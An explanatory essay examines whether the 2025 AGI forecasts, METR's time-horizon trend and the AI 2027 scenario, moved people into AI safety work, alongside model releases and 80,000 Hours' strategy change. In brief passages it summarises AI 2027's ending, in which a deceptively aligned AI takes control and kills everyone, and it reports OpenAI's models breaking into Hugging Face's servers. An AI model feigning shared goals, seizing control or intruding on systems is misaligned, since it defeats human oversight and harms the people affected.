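# Did the AI Forecasts of 2025 Move People into AI Safety Work?

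## The forecasts, the model releases and the career moves in question

AI safety is the effort to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence, including human extinction. In the spring of 2025, two widely read forecasts gave rough dates for the arrival of very powerful AI, and over the same period more people began looking for jobs in the field. The timing alone doesn't show that the forecasts brought them in, because AI companies launched markedly better models in the same months and the field was already growing.

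Safety work here means paid or funded work on reducing those risks, in research, policy or support roles. Much of the research consists of testing. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited outside researchers to try its next models and suggested that they build evaluations of dangerous abilities, or controlled demonstrations of how a model could do serious harm. People do safety work in AI companies, nonprofits and government bodies such as the British and American AI safety institutes. Policy staff often have mixed careers. Manuel's repost of the AI 2027 scenario on an online forum included short biographies of its writers: Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy and done technical safety research, while Romeo Dean, still a student at Harvard, had held a policy fellowship. People commonly enter the field through fellowships, which are usually funded placements of a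 few months under a mentor.

Four terms need fixing.

- **AGI**, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Definitions vary. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, has a close variant: technology that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above human level.
- A **timeline** is someone's estimate of when AGI or something like it will arrive. At the start of 2025 forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, expected strong AGI in July 2031, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* Short timelines put it within about five years, so the Metaculus crowd fell just outside.
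- A **release** is the public launch of a new model that shows a clear gain in ability.
- **Inflow** is the number of people trying to enter safety work in a given period. It differs from the number hired, which depends on budgets: if applications for thirty places double, there are still thirty places.

### What appeared, and when

In June 2024, before the forecasts of 2025, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a book-length series of essays. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", based on a count of orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. Computing power for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added about as much again, for a combined gain of tenfold a year, or ten thousandfold over four years. Aschenbrenner also counted gains from "unhobbling",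 which meant turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. The four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken models from roughly a preschooler's abilities to those of a smart high-school student, so he argued that the same growth should bring another jump of that size by 2027. After that, he wrote, hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI could do AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

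The arithmetic concerns inputs. The step from inputs to abilities rests on a judgement, the comparison with schoolchildren, and Kannegieter objected within two months that the case depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The essays' date matters more here than their argument. They came out three months before the first reasoning model, so a short timeline with a specific year was already circulating when that model appeared. They also reached some of the same readers as AI 2027. Haggstrom had pointed people to Aschenbrenner for almost exactly ten months before switching to AI 2027 two days after it appeared (Haggstrom 2025, *Recommending the AI 2027 report by Kokotajlo and collaborators*). If dated forecasts draw people into the field on their own, some of the effect ought to show up in the second half of 2024.

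Two forecasts followed in the spring of 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling around every seven months. Extrapolating from that trend, METR forecast that in under five years agents would handle a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers, is a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates its own research and ends up with AI that surpasses humans at everything.

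80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the careers nonprofit would put its proactive effort into AGI, which it thought plausible by 2030. Bowerman's (2025) copy of the announcement, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, is dated 20 March, one day after METR's post and two weeks before AI 2027. Organisations do not normally change their strategy in a day, so neither publication is a likely cause. The change could still have brought more people into AI safety work on its own, because 80,000 Hours advises people on careers, headhunts for open roles and runs a job board.

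The releases began with o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, and ChatGPT users could try an early version the same day. OpenAI unveiled its successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (2024). VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3 mini* reported that only selected outside researchers could use it at first, for safety testing. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on 31 January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and the full o3 on 16 April (OpenAI, 2025), thirteen days after AI 2027. A jump in applications in May 2025 would therefore have come soon after both a famous forecast and a major release, and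 its timing alone would not show which of them caused it.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) made the new model available to every user in August 2025. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls GPT-5 as exactly on the existing trend in technical terms but "a massive flop" in the public imagination. The mood changed with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presented as the best model in the world for coding and agents. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* records that the model ranked only second at launch on the research group's broad index. Programmers were impressed that they could leave it to work alone on a sizeable project. If releases moved people into safety work, the improvements those people noticed may be a better guide to that effect than benchmark gains.

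Claude Mythos Preview does not count as a release. Anthropic (2026) described it as an "unreleased frontier model" and gave it to a group of companies to find security flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, confirms that access was very restricted. Almost everyone else could only read about what it could do, as with o3 in its first weeks. In that respect, a closed model works more like a forecast than a product.

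Two events of other kinds could also have caused any rise in inflow after the summer of 2026. In early July, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Forlini (2026) describes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates the statement to Tuesday the 8th, while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, give the 9th and describe a surge of public attention in the days after it. Coxon cited the recent security incidents among the signs of danger, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

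| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness" | Forecast |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI launches an early version of o1 | Release |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI unveils o3 | Announcement; selected testers only |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI launches o3-mini | Release |
| 19 March 2025 | METR publishes its time-horizon post | Measurement and forecast |
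| 20 March 2025 | 80,000 Hours announces its change of strategy | Institutional decision |
| 3 April 2025 | Kokotajlo and co-writers publish AI 2027 | Forecast |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI launches the full o3 | Release |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 | Release |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5 | Release |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Announcement; selected partners only |
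| July to October 2026 | Security incidents and resignations, among them the Hugging Face break-in (early July) and Coxon's departure (8 or 9 September) | Incidents and warnings |

### One engineer, several causes

A hypothetical software engineer tries o3-mini, the only o3-family model available to her, on January 31, 2025. It takes a minute to fix a bug she had spent an afternoon on. She reads AI 2027 in April and applies to an AI safety fellowship in May.

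She might well say she applied because of AI 2027. The scenario may have been the proximate cause, the last event that tipped her decision, but background conditions had made her more receptive to it. She had seen a model do an afternoon's work in a minute, and perhaps she also had some savings or a friend already in the field. If she had read the same scenario in 2022, she might have taken it for science fiction. The proximate cause may also have been something more ordinary, such as the fellowship's closing date.

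The forecast's contribution depends on what the engineer would have done without it. She might have applied in May anyway. She might have waited until the autumn, in which case the forecast changed the timing of her move but added nobody to the field in the long run. Or she might never have applied, in which case it still matters whether the forecast would have moved her without the model release. A forecast *amplifies* a release when the release moves more people with the forecast than it would have moved alone. It *stands in for* a release when it moves people who had not noticed the release or were not persuaded by it. The engineer, as described, looks like a case of amplifying. A colleague who never opened o3-mini, or who tried it and was unimpressed, and who then applied because of AI 2027, would be a case of standing in.

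To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose that ten in every thousand engineers apply if they encounter neither a new model nor a forecast, and twenty if they only try the model. If forecasts only amplify the effect of trying the model, reading one without trying the model leaves the figure at ten, while doing both raises it to forty. If forecasts mainly substitute for trying the model, reading one might produce twenty-five applicants, whether or not the engineers also try the model. The forecast then adds fifteen applicants among those who had not tried the model and only five among those who had. Both effects can operate at once in a real population, but a fellowship's organisers see only the total number of applicants and cannot sort them into these groups unless they ask.

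A forecast that stands in for direct experience of the models still depends on them. METR drew its trend line from tests of actual AI systems, so a reader who had never used one still learned from the chart how fast they were improving. The question is whether reading such an account was enough to move people into AI safety work, or whether they needed to use the models themselves.

There are three views to weigh:

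1. The forecasts moved people, who without them would have stayed where they were or moved later.
2. The releases moved people, and the forecasts mostly put into words what anyone using the new models could already see.
3. The growth was already under way, and the spring of 2025 fell on a curve that was rising for older reasons.

Wiblin combines the first two, saying that belief in short timelines spread after o1 and o3, and that the enormous coverage of AI 2027 then "shifted the vibes as well". Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, which made a very popular video about the scenario, so this is a participant's account. It also describes a change in opinion, and people can come to expect AGI by 2030 without changing jobs.

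The explanations give different predictions only when forecasts and releases pull apart.

| Explanation | Timelines lengthen while better models keep coming | Timelines shorten with no notable release |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts amplify releases | Inflow keeps growing, but more slowly | Little change, unless an earlier release is still fresh |
| Forecasts stand in for releases | Inflow falls back, mostly among people with little direct experience of new models | Inflow rises |
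| Releases do the work alone | Inflow keeps growing at the pace of the releases | No change |
| Growth was already under way | Inflow stays on its earlier path | Inflow stays on its earlier path |

The second half of 2025 came close to the middle column: opinion shifted towards longer timelines while, on Wiblin's reading of the data, AI advanced at least as fast as ever. Examples of the right-hand column are harder to find, since forecasters usually shorten their timelines because a new model has surprised them.

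Even the better case is an imperfect test. Fellowships open for applications at set times, and people take months to decide, so a change of mood in October may not show up in the counts until the following spring. By then Claude Opus 4.5 was out and the mood had changed again. Revisions also tend to reach fewer people than the forecasts they correct. An engineer who read AI 2027 in April may never have heard that its writers later pushed their dates back, and would keep acting on the original ones. Steady inflow in late 2025 would therefore be only weak evidence against the forecasts' influence, whereas a clear fall would be strong evidence for it.

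## How METR's time horizons and AI 2027 were made

What went into a forecast partly determines whether it could move people independently of the model releases. AI 2027 starts from METR's trend line, assumes that it will steepen, and tells a story about where it leads.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the paper behind its March 2025 post, METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing financial trades takes eight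 hours, and the longest task takes around thirty.

METR got these times by timing people as they did the tasks. It recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for finishing and for being quick. Staff timed one another on the tasks that take seconds. The attempts, more than 800 in all, took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. METR had to rely on its researchers' estimates for 21 tasks.

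METR then ran AI agents on the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is a language model inside a simple program that lets it run commands on a computer. Each run counted as a success or a failure, and for each model METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success at any task length:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

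Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. This horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in the paper. METR's summary gives it as around 50 minutes, while a later comparison in the same paper gives 59 minutes, with an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, a β of about 1 reproduces the 59- and 15-minute figures, and the odds of success are then the 50% horizon divided by the task length. Those odds are 59 to 15, or roughly four to one, for a 15-minute task and about one to four for a four-hour task.

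In the last step, METR plotted each model's horizon against the date when its developer announced it, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth. The horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, or about every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The models of 2019 and 2020 fail every task longer than a minute, so to include them METR wrote 66 very short tasks on which they could score above zero.

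A revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) added o3, which had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, compared with two seconds for GPT-2. The doubling time fell slightly to 207 days. o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain.

### A month of work in 2029, or in 2027

METR extended the trend line to tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. It chose a month partly because new employees often need about that long to become useful, so an AI that could handle such tasks might also be able to learn a job.

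To grow from 50 minutes to 167 hours, a factor of 200, the time horizon has to double about 7.6 times. If each doubling takes seven months, that takes 53 months from March 2025, which ends in the second half of 2029. If each doubling takes four months, it takes just under 31 months and ends around October 2027.

The four-month figure has some support in the data. Using only models from 2024, METR's first paper found a doubling time of 104 days, and the revised version found 143, but both estimates are based on very few models. METR thought that training models to act as agents might have sped up growth lastingly, or might have produced easy gains that would not recur. Its central estimate for a one-month horizon was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. If the faster recent trend continued, there was a 50% chance of reaching that horizon in 2027 or early 2028.

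The date when AI can do month-long tasks depends much more on how fast the time horizon doubles than on its starting length. If the true horizon in March 2025 was a tenth of what METR measured, AI needs another 3.3 doublings, which delays the date by less than two years. If each doubling takes twice as long as METR found, the delay is almost four and a half years. Most objections to METR's work concern the starting length.

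### Objections to the measure

Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and are marked by a program. Few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with other people. METR scored all but the shortest tasks on 16 signs of messiness. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Each extra point lowered success by about 8%, after allowing for task length. METR reports that models had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which is reassuring about the rate of improvement, but only for tasks in the lower half of the scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new results, also reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by a program.

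Another complaint is that an agent that fails half the time is not much use. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) pointed to the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. But both horizons double at almost exactly the same rate, so a stricter threshold lowers the trend line and barely changes its slope. An extrapolation from the 80% horizon of 15 minutes puts month-long tasks in 2030, about a year later than with the 50% horizon. METR has not tried to measure a 99% horizon, which would take far more tasks and almost perfect scoring. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

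The people METR timed were also new to the code. METR tested how much this matters on five real issues from its own software, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A one-hour horizon may therefore mean work that an experienced colleague would finish in three to twelve minutes. METR accepts this, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. At seven months per doubling, even a factor of 18 would delay the date when agents reach a given horizon by only about two and a half years.

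In a later criticism of the slope, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They estimated GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, and METR put o1's at 39, so models crossed this range just before METR published. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may have come from how little the tasks in this range differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and horizons kept growing quickly after models had passed this range.

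### The AI 2027 scenario and its dates

Nikola Jurkovic, who built AI 2027's timelines model with the forecaster Eli Lifland, also co-wrote the METR paper. METR thanked Lifland and Romeo Dean, both of whom worked on AI 2027, for comments on drafts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, called METR's trend "a great place for a forecast to start" in *Beyond The Last Horizon*.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Lifland, Dean and Thomas Larsen worked on it with him, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned the material into a readable story. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and AI far beyond any human by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain and the US government keep racing China, and an AI that only pretends to share human goals takes control and kills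 everyone. In the other, they slow down and regain control of the technology, and humanity survives.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI agent that does the coding work of AI research 30 times faster than an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Most of the median arrival dates from Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, a forecasting company they consulted, were later than the date in the AI 2027 story.

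| Forecaster, April 2025 | Extending the time horizon | Benchmarks and gaps | Final view (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| FutureSearch | None given | 2032 | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

For AGI, Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The year in the title was closer to the mode, the single most likely year. The two differ because delays can be very long, while nothing can arrive earlier than today. In Lifland's version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model, for instance, 2027 was the most likely year but half the probability lay after December 2028. The title also had a history. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when the first draft got under way in January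 2024, and he moved it to 2028 only in February 2025. (Both men have since moved their dates later and then earlier again.)

*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives the FutureSearch forecasters' reasons for expecting a longer wait. Governments might intervene, a war over Taiwan might cause delays, and AI companies might have setbacks or other priorities. So anyone who remembered only "2027" from the project had an earlier date in mind than its main forecasters did.

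### The timelines model

The simpler of the two methods extends METR's trend. Lifland and Jurkovic began with the 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-term trend of seven months and the recent trend of 3.5 months. They then estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he set the requirement at ten years on METR's tasks because they are much cleaner.

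They also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take longer. Jurkovic's numbers were similar. If each doubling is quicker, the first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. After n doublings the total is

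4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the horizon on that curve becomes infinite in December 2028. The table shows how this changes the dates, counting from March 2025 and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
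|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,000 working years | 22.9 | October 2033 | August 2028 |

Lifland's stricter requirement adds more than two years to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, and eight months if doublings accelerate. In the accelerating case, the time horizon grows from ten years of work to a thousand in only four months.

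Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for expecting acceleration. Horizons had grown faster since 2024, and moving from one-month projects to two-month ones seems to require fewer new skills than moving from one-day projects to two-day ones. METR had also argued in its paper that an AGI that can do everything human experts can would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards if anyone builds one. Every version of the model, including the one with nominally constant doublings, adds further acceleration by assuming that better AI helps to do AI research.

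Lifland put more weight on the other method, benchmarks and gaps. It starts when AI matches the best human performance on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, and adds up the time needed to get from there to real work. Lifland allowed 18 months for time horizons to reach about a month, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests, 3 for handling multiple projects and specialised ones, 7 for becoming cheap and fast enough, and 5.5 for anything overlooked. These add up to about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress, before accounting for AI speeding up the research. FutureSearch's figures add up to more than six years.

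Most of these numbers are judgements. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that forecasters have tried this approach before and that new gaps keep appearing once AI closes the old ones. A reply agreed that this had happened but argued that earlier benchmarks were much more obviously far from the goal. The extra time allowed for anything overlooked is meant to cover this problem, and FutureSearch allowed almost three times as much as Lifland did.

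### titotal's critique and the reply

By June 2025, almost a million people had visited the scenario's website, and a computational physicist who writes as titotal had read the model's code. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) focuses on the accelerating curve, which reaches infinity on a fixed date, so the starting point hardly matters. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still put the most likely arrival of a superhuman coder in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Both matched the past equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a time horizon of a few months.

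Lifland granted in the comments that the choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary", but found titotal's alternative less plausible. That December, the AI Futures Project answered in full in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The group defended acceleration and wished it had given it more than 45%. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and steady doubling never reaches one. This is a good argument that growth must speed up at some point. It doesn't show that the speedup starts at 15 minutes or that 10% is the right rate, and the dates depend on both.

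titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was already 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic himself put the benefit of AI tools at 3 to 30%. The cause was largely a bug. If AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 today and 8.5 once superhuman coders exist, the factor halfway should have been 1.87, and the code made it 3.06. Fixing this alone delayed the median by about nine months.

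The writers had also shared a graph as AI 2027's prediction, although their forecasting model had not produced it. The graph left out the two earliest AI models, which fitted the curve less well. Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the forecasting model and apologised. titotal found that the simulation ignored the published curve for progress on RE-Bench and instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland replied that forecasters should adjust a calculation by judgement, but accepted that the write-up should have made this clearer.

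The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. After all the corrections, Lifland's median on the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A model that shifts by 27 months when corrected cannot support a particular year, though it can support the weaker claim the writers say they are making, that 2027 was a serious possibility. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data, with dates for a superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to never. The AI Futures Project liked that part of the critique.

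The two sides differed more over what people should do with such a model. titotal objected most to readers "basing life decisions" on it and reported having seen this happen, but didn't say how many people had done so or which decisions they had made. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid the issue, because someone choosing whether to go to law school takes a view on when AGI will come, even by ignoring the question. He preferred a flawed calculation to none. Both recommended plans that still make sense if the dates turn out wrong.

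### Where the measure stands in late 2026

METR has run short of hard tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

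Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could say little about the upper limit of its time horizon. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, Understanding AI reported. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. Small choices in the analysis had also begun to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the graph ends there and omits models released since then.

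Before the measure reached its limit, its results fit the faster of the two extrapolations better. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the best in February 2026 would have been about two and a half hours, compared with about five and a half if they had doubled every four months. Even the low end of Opus 4.6's wide interval is double the seven-month figure. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

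None of this confirms AI 2027's accelerating curve, in which the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and gets shorter. Between March 2025 and May 2026, that curve and a constant four-month doubling time both give three and a half doublings. The two differ clearly only at longer horizons, where METR has too few tasks to tell them apart.

### Every point is a release

Each point on METR's graph shows one model's time horizon, plotted at the model's release date. The date doesn't affect how METR calculates the horizon. METR gave readers an understandable unit and a trend line they could extend.

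METR posted o3's time horizon on 16 April 2025, the same day that OpenAI launched the full model, so any effect of the measurement on application counts cannot be separated from the effect of the model. METR posted Claude Opus 4.5's horizon 25 days after the model's release, but that gap is still too short to show up in fellowship applications.

AI 2027's influence is easier to separate from that of the model releases than the influence of METR's graph, where part of the credit belongs to the models plotted on it. AI 2027 did take its starting horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the group's next forecasting model also relied on METR's measurements, as the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. But the writers supplied the accelerating doublings, the year in the title and the two endings, which nobody could have learned by using o3. If people say that the takeover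 story or the date 2027 moved them, they are describing an influence that the models alone could not have had.

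## The case that the forecasts moved people into safety work

AI 2027 reached a very large audience for a piece of writing about AI risk. It gave dates, so anyone who believed it had a reason to change jobs soon, and its writers told readers which programmes to apply to. A careers organisation then turned it into a film that millions of people watched. But nobody has measured how many readers or viewers went on to apply.

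### How many people AI 2027 reached

The scenario's website reached almost a million visitors within a few weeks, and 166,000 people watched Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander discuss it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Kokotajlo also appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and on the show of Glenn Beck, a conservative host. Team members spoke at Harvard and OpenAI.

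Introducing a later interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) said that millions of people had read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. In a clip, Vance said that he was worried and had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". His interest may have made policy work look more promising, but it is weak evidence about who applied for fellowships.

Many visitors to a website leave without reading much, but with an audience this large, even a tiny response would be noticeable. If one visitor in 10,000 applied, that would be about a hundred applications, a significant number for a programme with thirty places. But the visitor count doesn't show whether the rate was that high or only one in a million, which would mean a single applicant.

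Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, discussed the scenario with Jessica Dai in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang thought it was too close to science fiction for the general public and not much use to people already in the field. That left "a very specific slice of person", someone who works in tech and is open to the idea but can't see how it would happen. Huang meant this as a criticism, but such people are also obvious candidates for a safety fellowship, so the scenario could have failed with most readers and still produced plenty of applicants.

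### Why a date might change a career

A benchmark score measures what a model can do now. METR's trend line did give a date, around 2029 for month-long tasks, but readers had to work out what that meant for their own plans. AI 2027 made the implications much more obvious. In one of its endings, humanity loses control in 2027 and is extinct by 2030.

A simple calculation shows how a date like this affects a career plan. Suppose that someone in 2025 can either start safety work immediately or do a five-year doctorate first, and that the work only helps if it is done before AGI.

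| When AGI arrives | Useful years if they start now | Useful years after a doctorate | How much more useful the doctorate must make each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 20 | 15 | 1.33 times |
| Even odds of 2030 or 2045 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 1.67 times |
| 2030 | 5 | 0 | No improvement is enough |

A short timeline therefore favours quick routes into the field, such as a fellowship of a few months. Even a 50% chance of the early date makes the doctorate noticeably harder to justify. Career stage matters too. 80,000 Hours (2026), introducing a podcast with its co-founder Benjamin Todd, pointed out that a new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage. The official can use influence now, while the graduate may have to build some first.

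The calculation also shows that a forecast could raise inflow merely by making people move into safety work sooner. If this person was always going to work on safety after the doctorate, the forecast leads them to apply for a fellowship in 2025 instead of a job in 2030.

Readers who wanted to act could find instructions. In the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027*, the writers warned that "we may only have 2 years left" before humanity's fate was settled. They then listed ways into the field:

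- for policy, the Horizon, IAPS, Pivotal and ERA fellowships;
- for technical research, MATS, a mentoring programme;
- for journalism, the Tarbell fellowship.

They added that the opportunities were selective but readers should "err on the side of applying". They also recommended courses and student clubs, and linked to two job boards and to careers advice from 80,000 Hours. Unlike a benchmark chart or a new chatbot, the story came with a list of opportunities, so someone who had just finished reading about human extinction could have started an application the same evening.

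The same post was more cautious about dates than the scenario's title. Its first piece of advice was to act "with urgency but not certainty", and the colleague who wrote the footnotes put the chance of AGI by 2027 at only 15 to 20%. The post also advised people who could not contribute yet to consider preparing in case AGI came later, so someone who followed it closely might well have stayed at university.

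It was also a separate post, so many readers of the scenario may never have seen it. Dai couldn't find anything in the scenario about what its writers thought should be done. Huang wanted them to point out where people could still change the outcome, and suggested they should have waited until their policy recommendations were ready. Kokotajlo had replied to Huang online that the recommendations would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. His team didn't publish a full plan until 2026. In that plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the US and China agree to slow down. By then his suggestions for technical people included building devices that could verify such a deal, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary.

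Deadlines can also put people off. In Reboot, Huang describes a friend in AI safety who read the scenario, found it "really depressing" and felt discouraged. This is only one person, who may have kept working in the field anyway. But someone who concludes that two years is too short to make a difference has no reason to retrain, and a fellowship's records don't include people who never apply.

### 80,000 Hours changes its strategy

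An organisation that acts on a belief in short timelines can also move people into safety work. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also published research and advice on many others. In March 2025 it decided to put its proactive effort into AGI alone.

Bowerman's original announcement set out the evidence that AGI by 2030 was plausible:

- the combined forecast on Metaculus;
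- an analysis by Epoch AI of what might limit the growth of AI training;
- the views of insiders at the leading AI companies;
- a review of the arguments for and against short timelines by Convergence Analysis, a research group.

Neither METR's post, published the day before, nor AI 2027, which came out two weeks later, is on the list.

Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours, told a critic in the comments that the organisation had been discussing the change for more than a year, so the discussions began by early 2024, before Aschenbrenner's essays and o1. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) explained that it had restarted its headhunting service in 2023, partly because transformative AI now seemed more likely to come soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive.

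AI 2027 circulated as a draft before it was published. More than 100 people commented on a draft at the end of December 2024, Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun in an interview for jasmi.news, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. Some of the scenario's influence could therefore have come before its publication date. But there is no sign that the draft affected 80,000 Hours, whose discussions had begun long before.

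So a belief in short timelines changed what 80,000 Hours did, but that belief didn't come from the two famous publications of that spring. Forecasts still played some part, since the evidence for short timelines included the Metaculus predictions and a review of arguments about timelines. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours also cited "the speed of recent AI progress", which anyone following the releases could see.

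#### What changed in its advice

80,000 Hours stopped writing new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI, although the old ones stayed online. It would keep listing other jobs but set a higher bar for them. It also suggested that readers check whether their actions matched their timelines, and consider work that would have an effect sooner. It did not think everyone who wanted to do good should work on AI.

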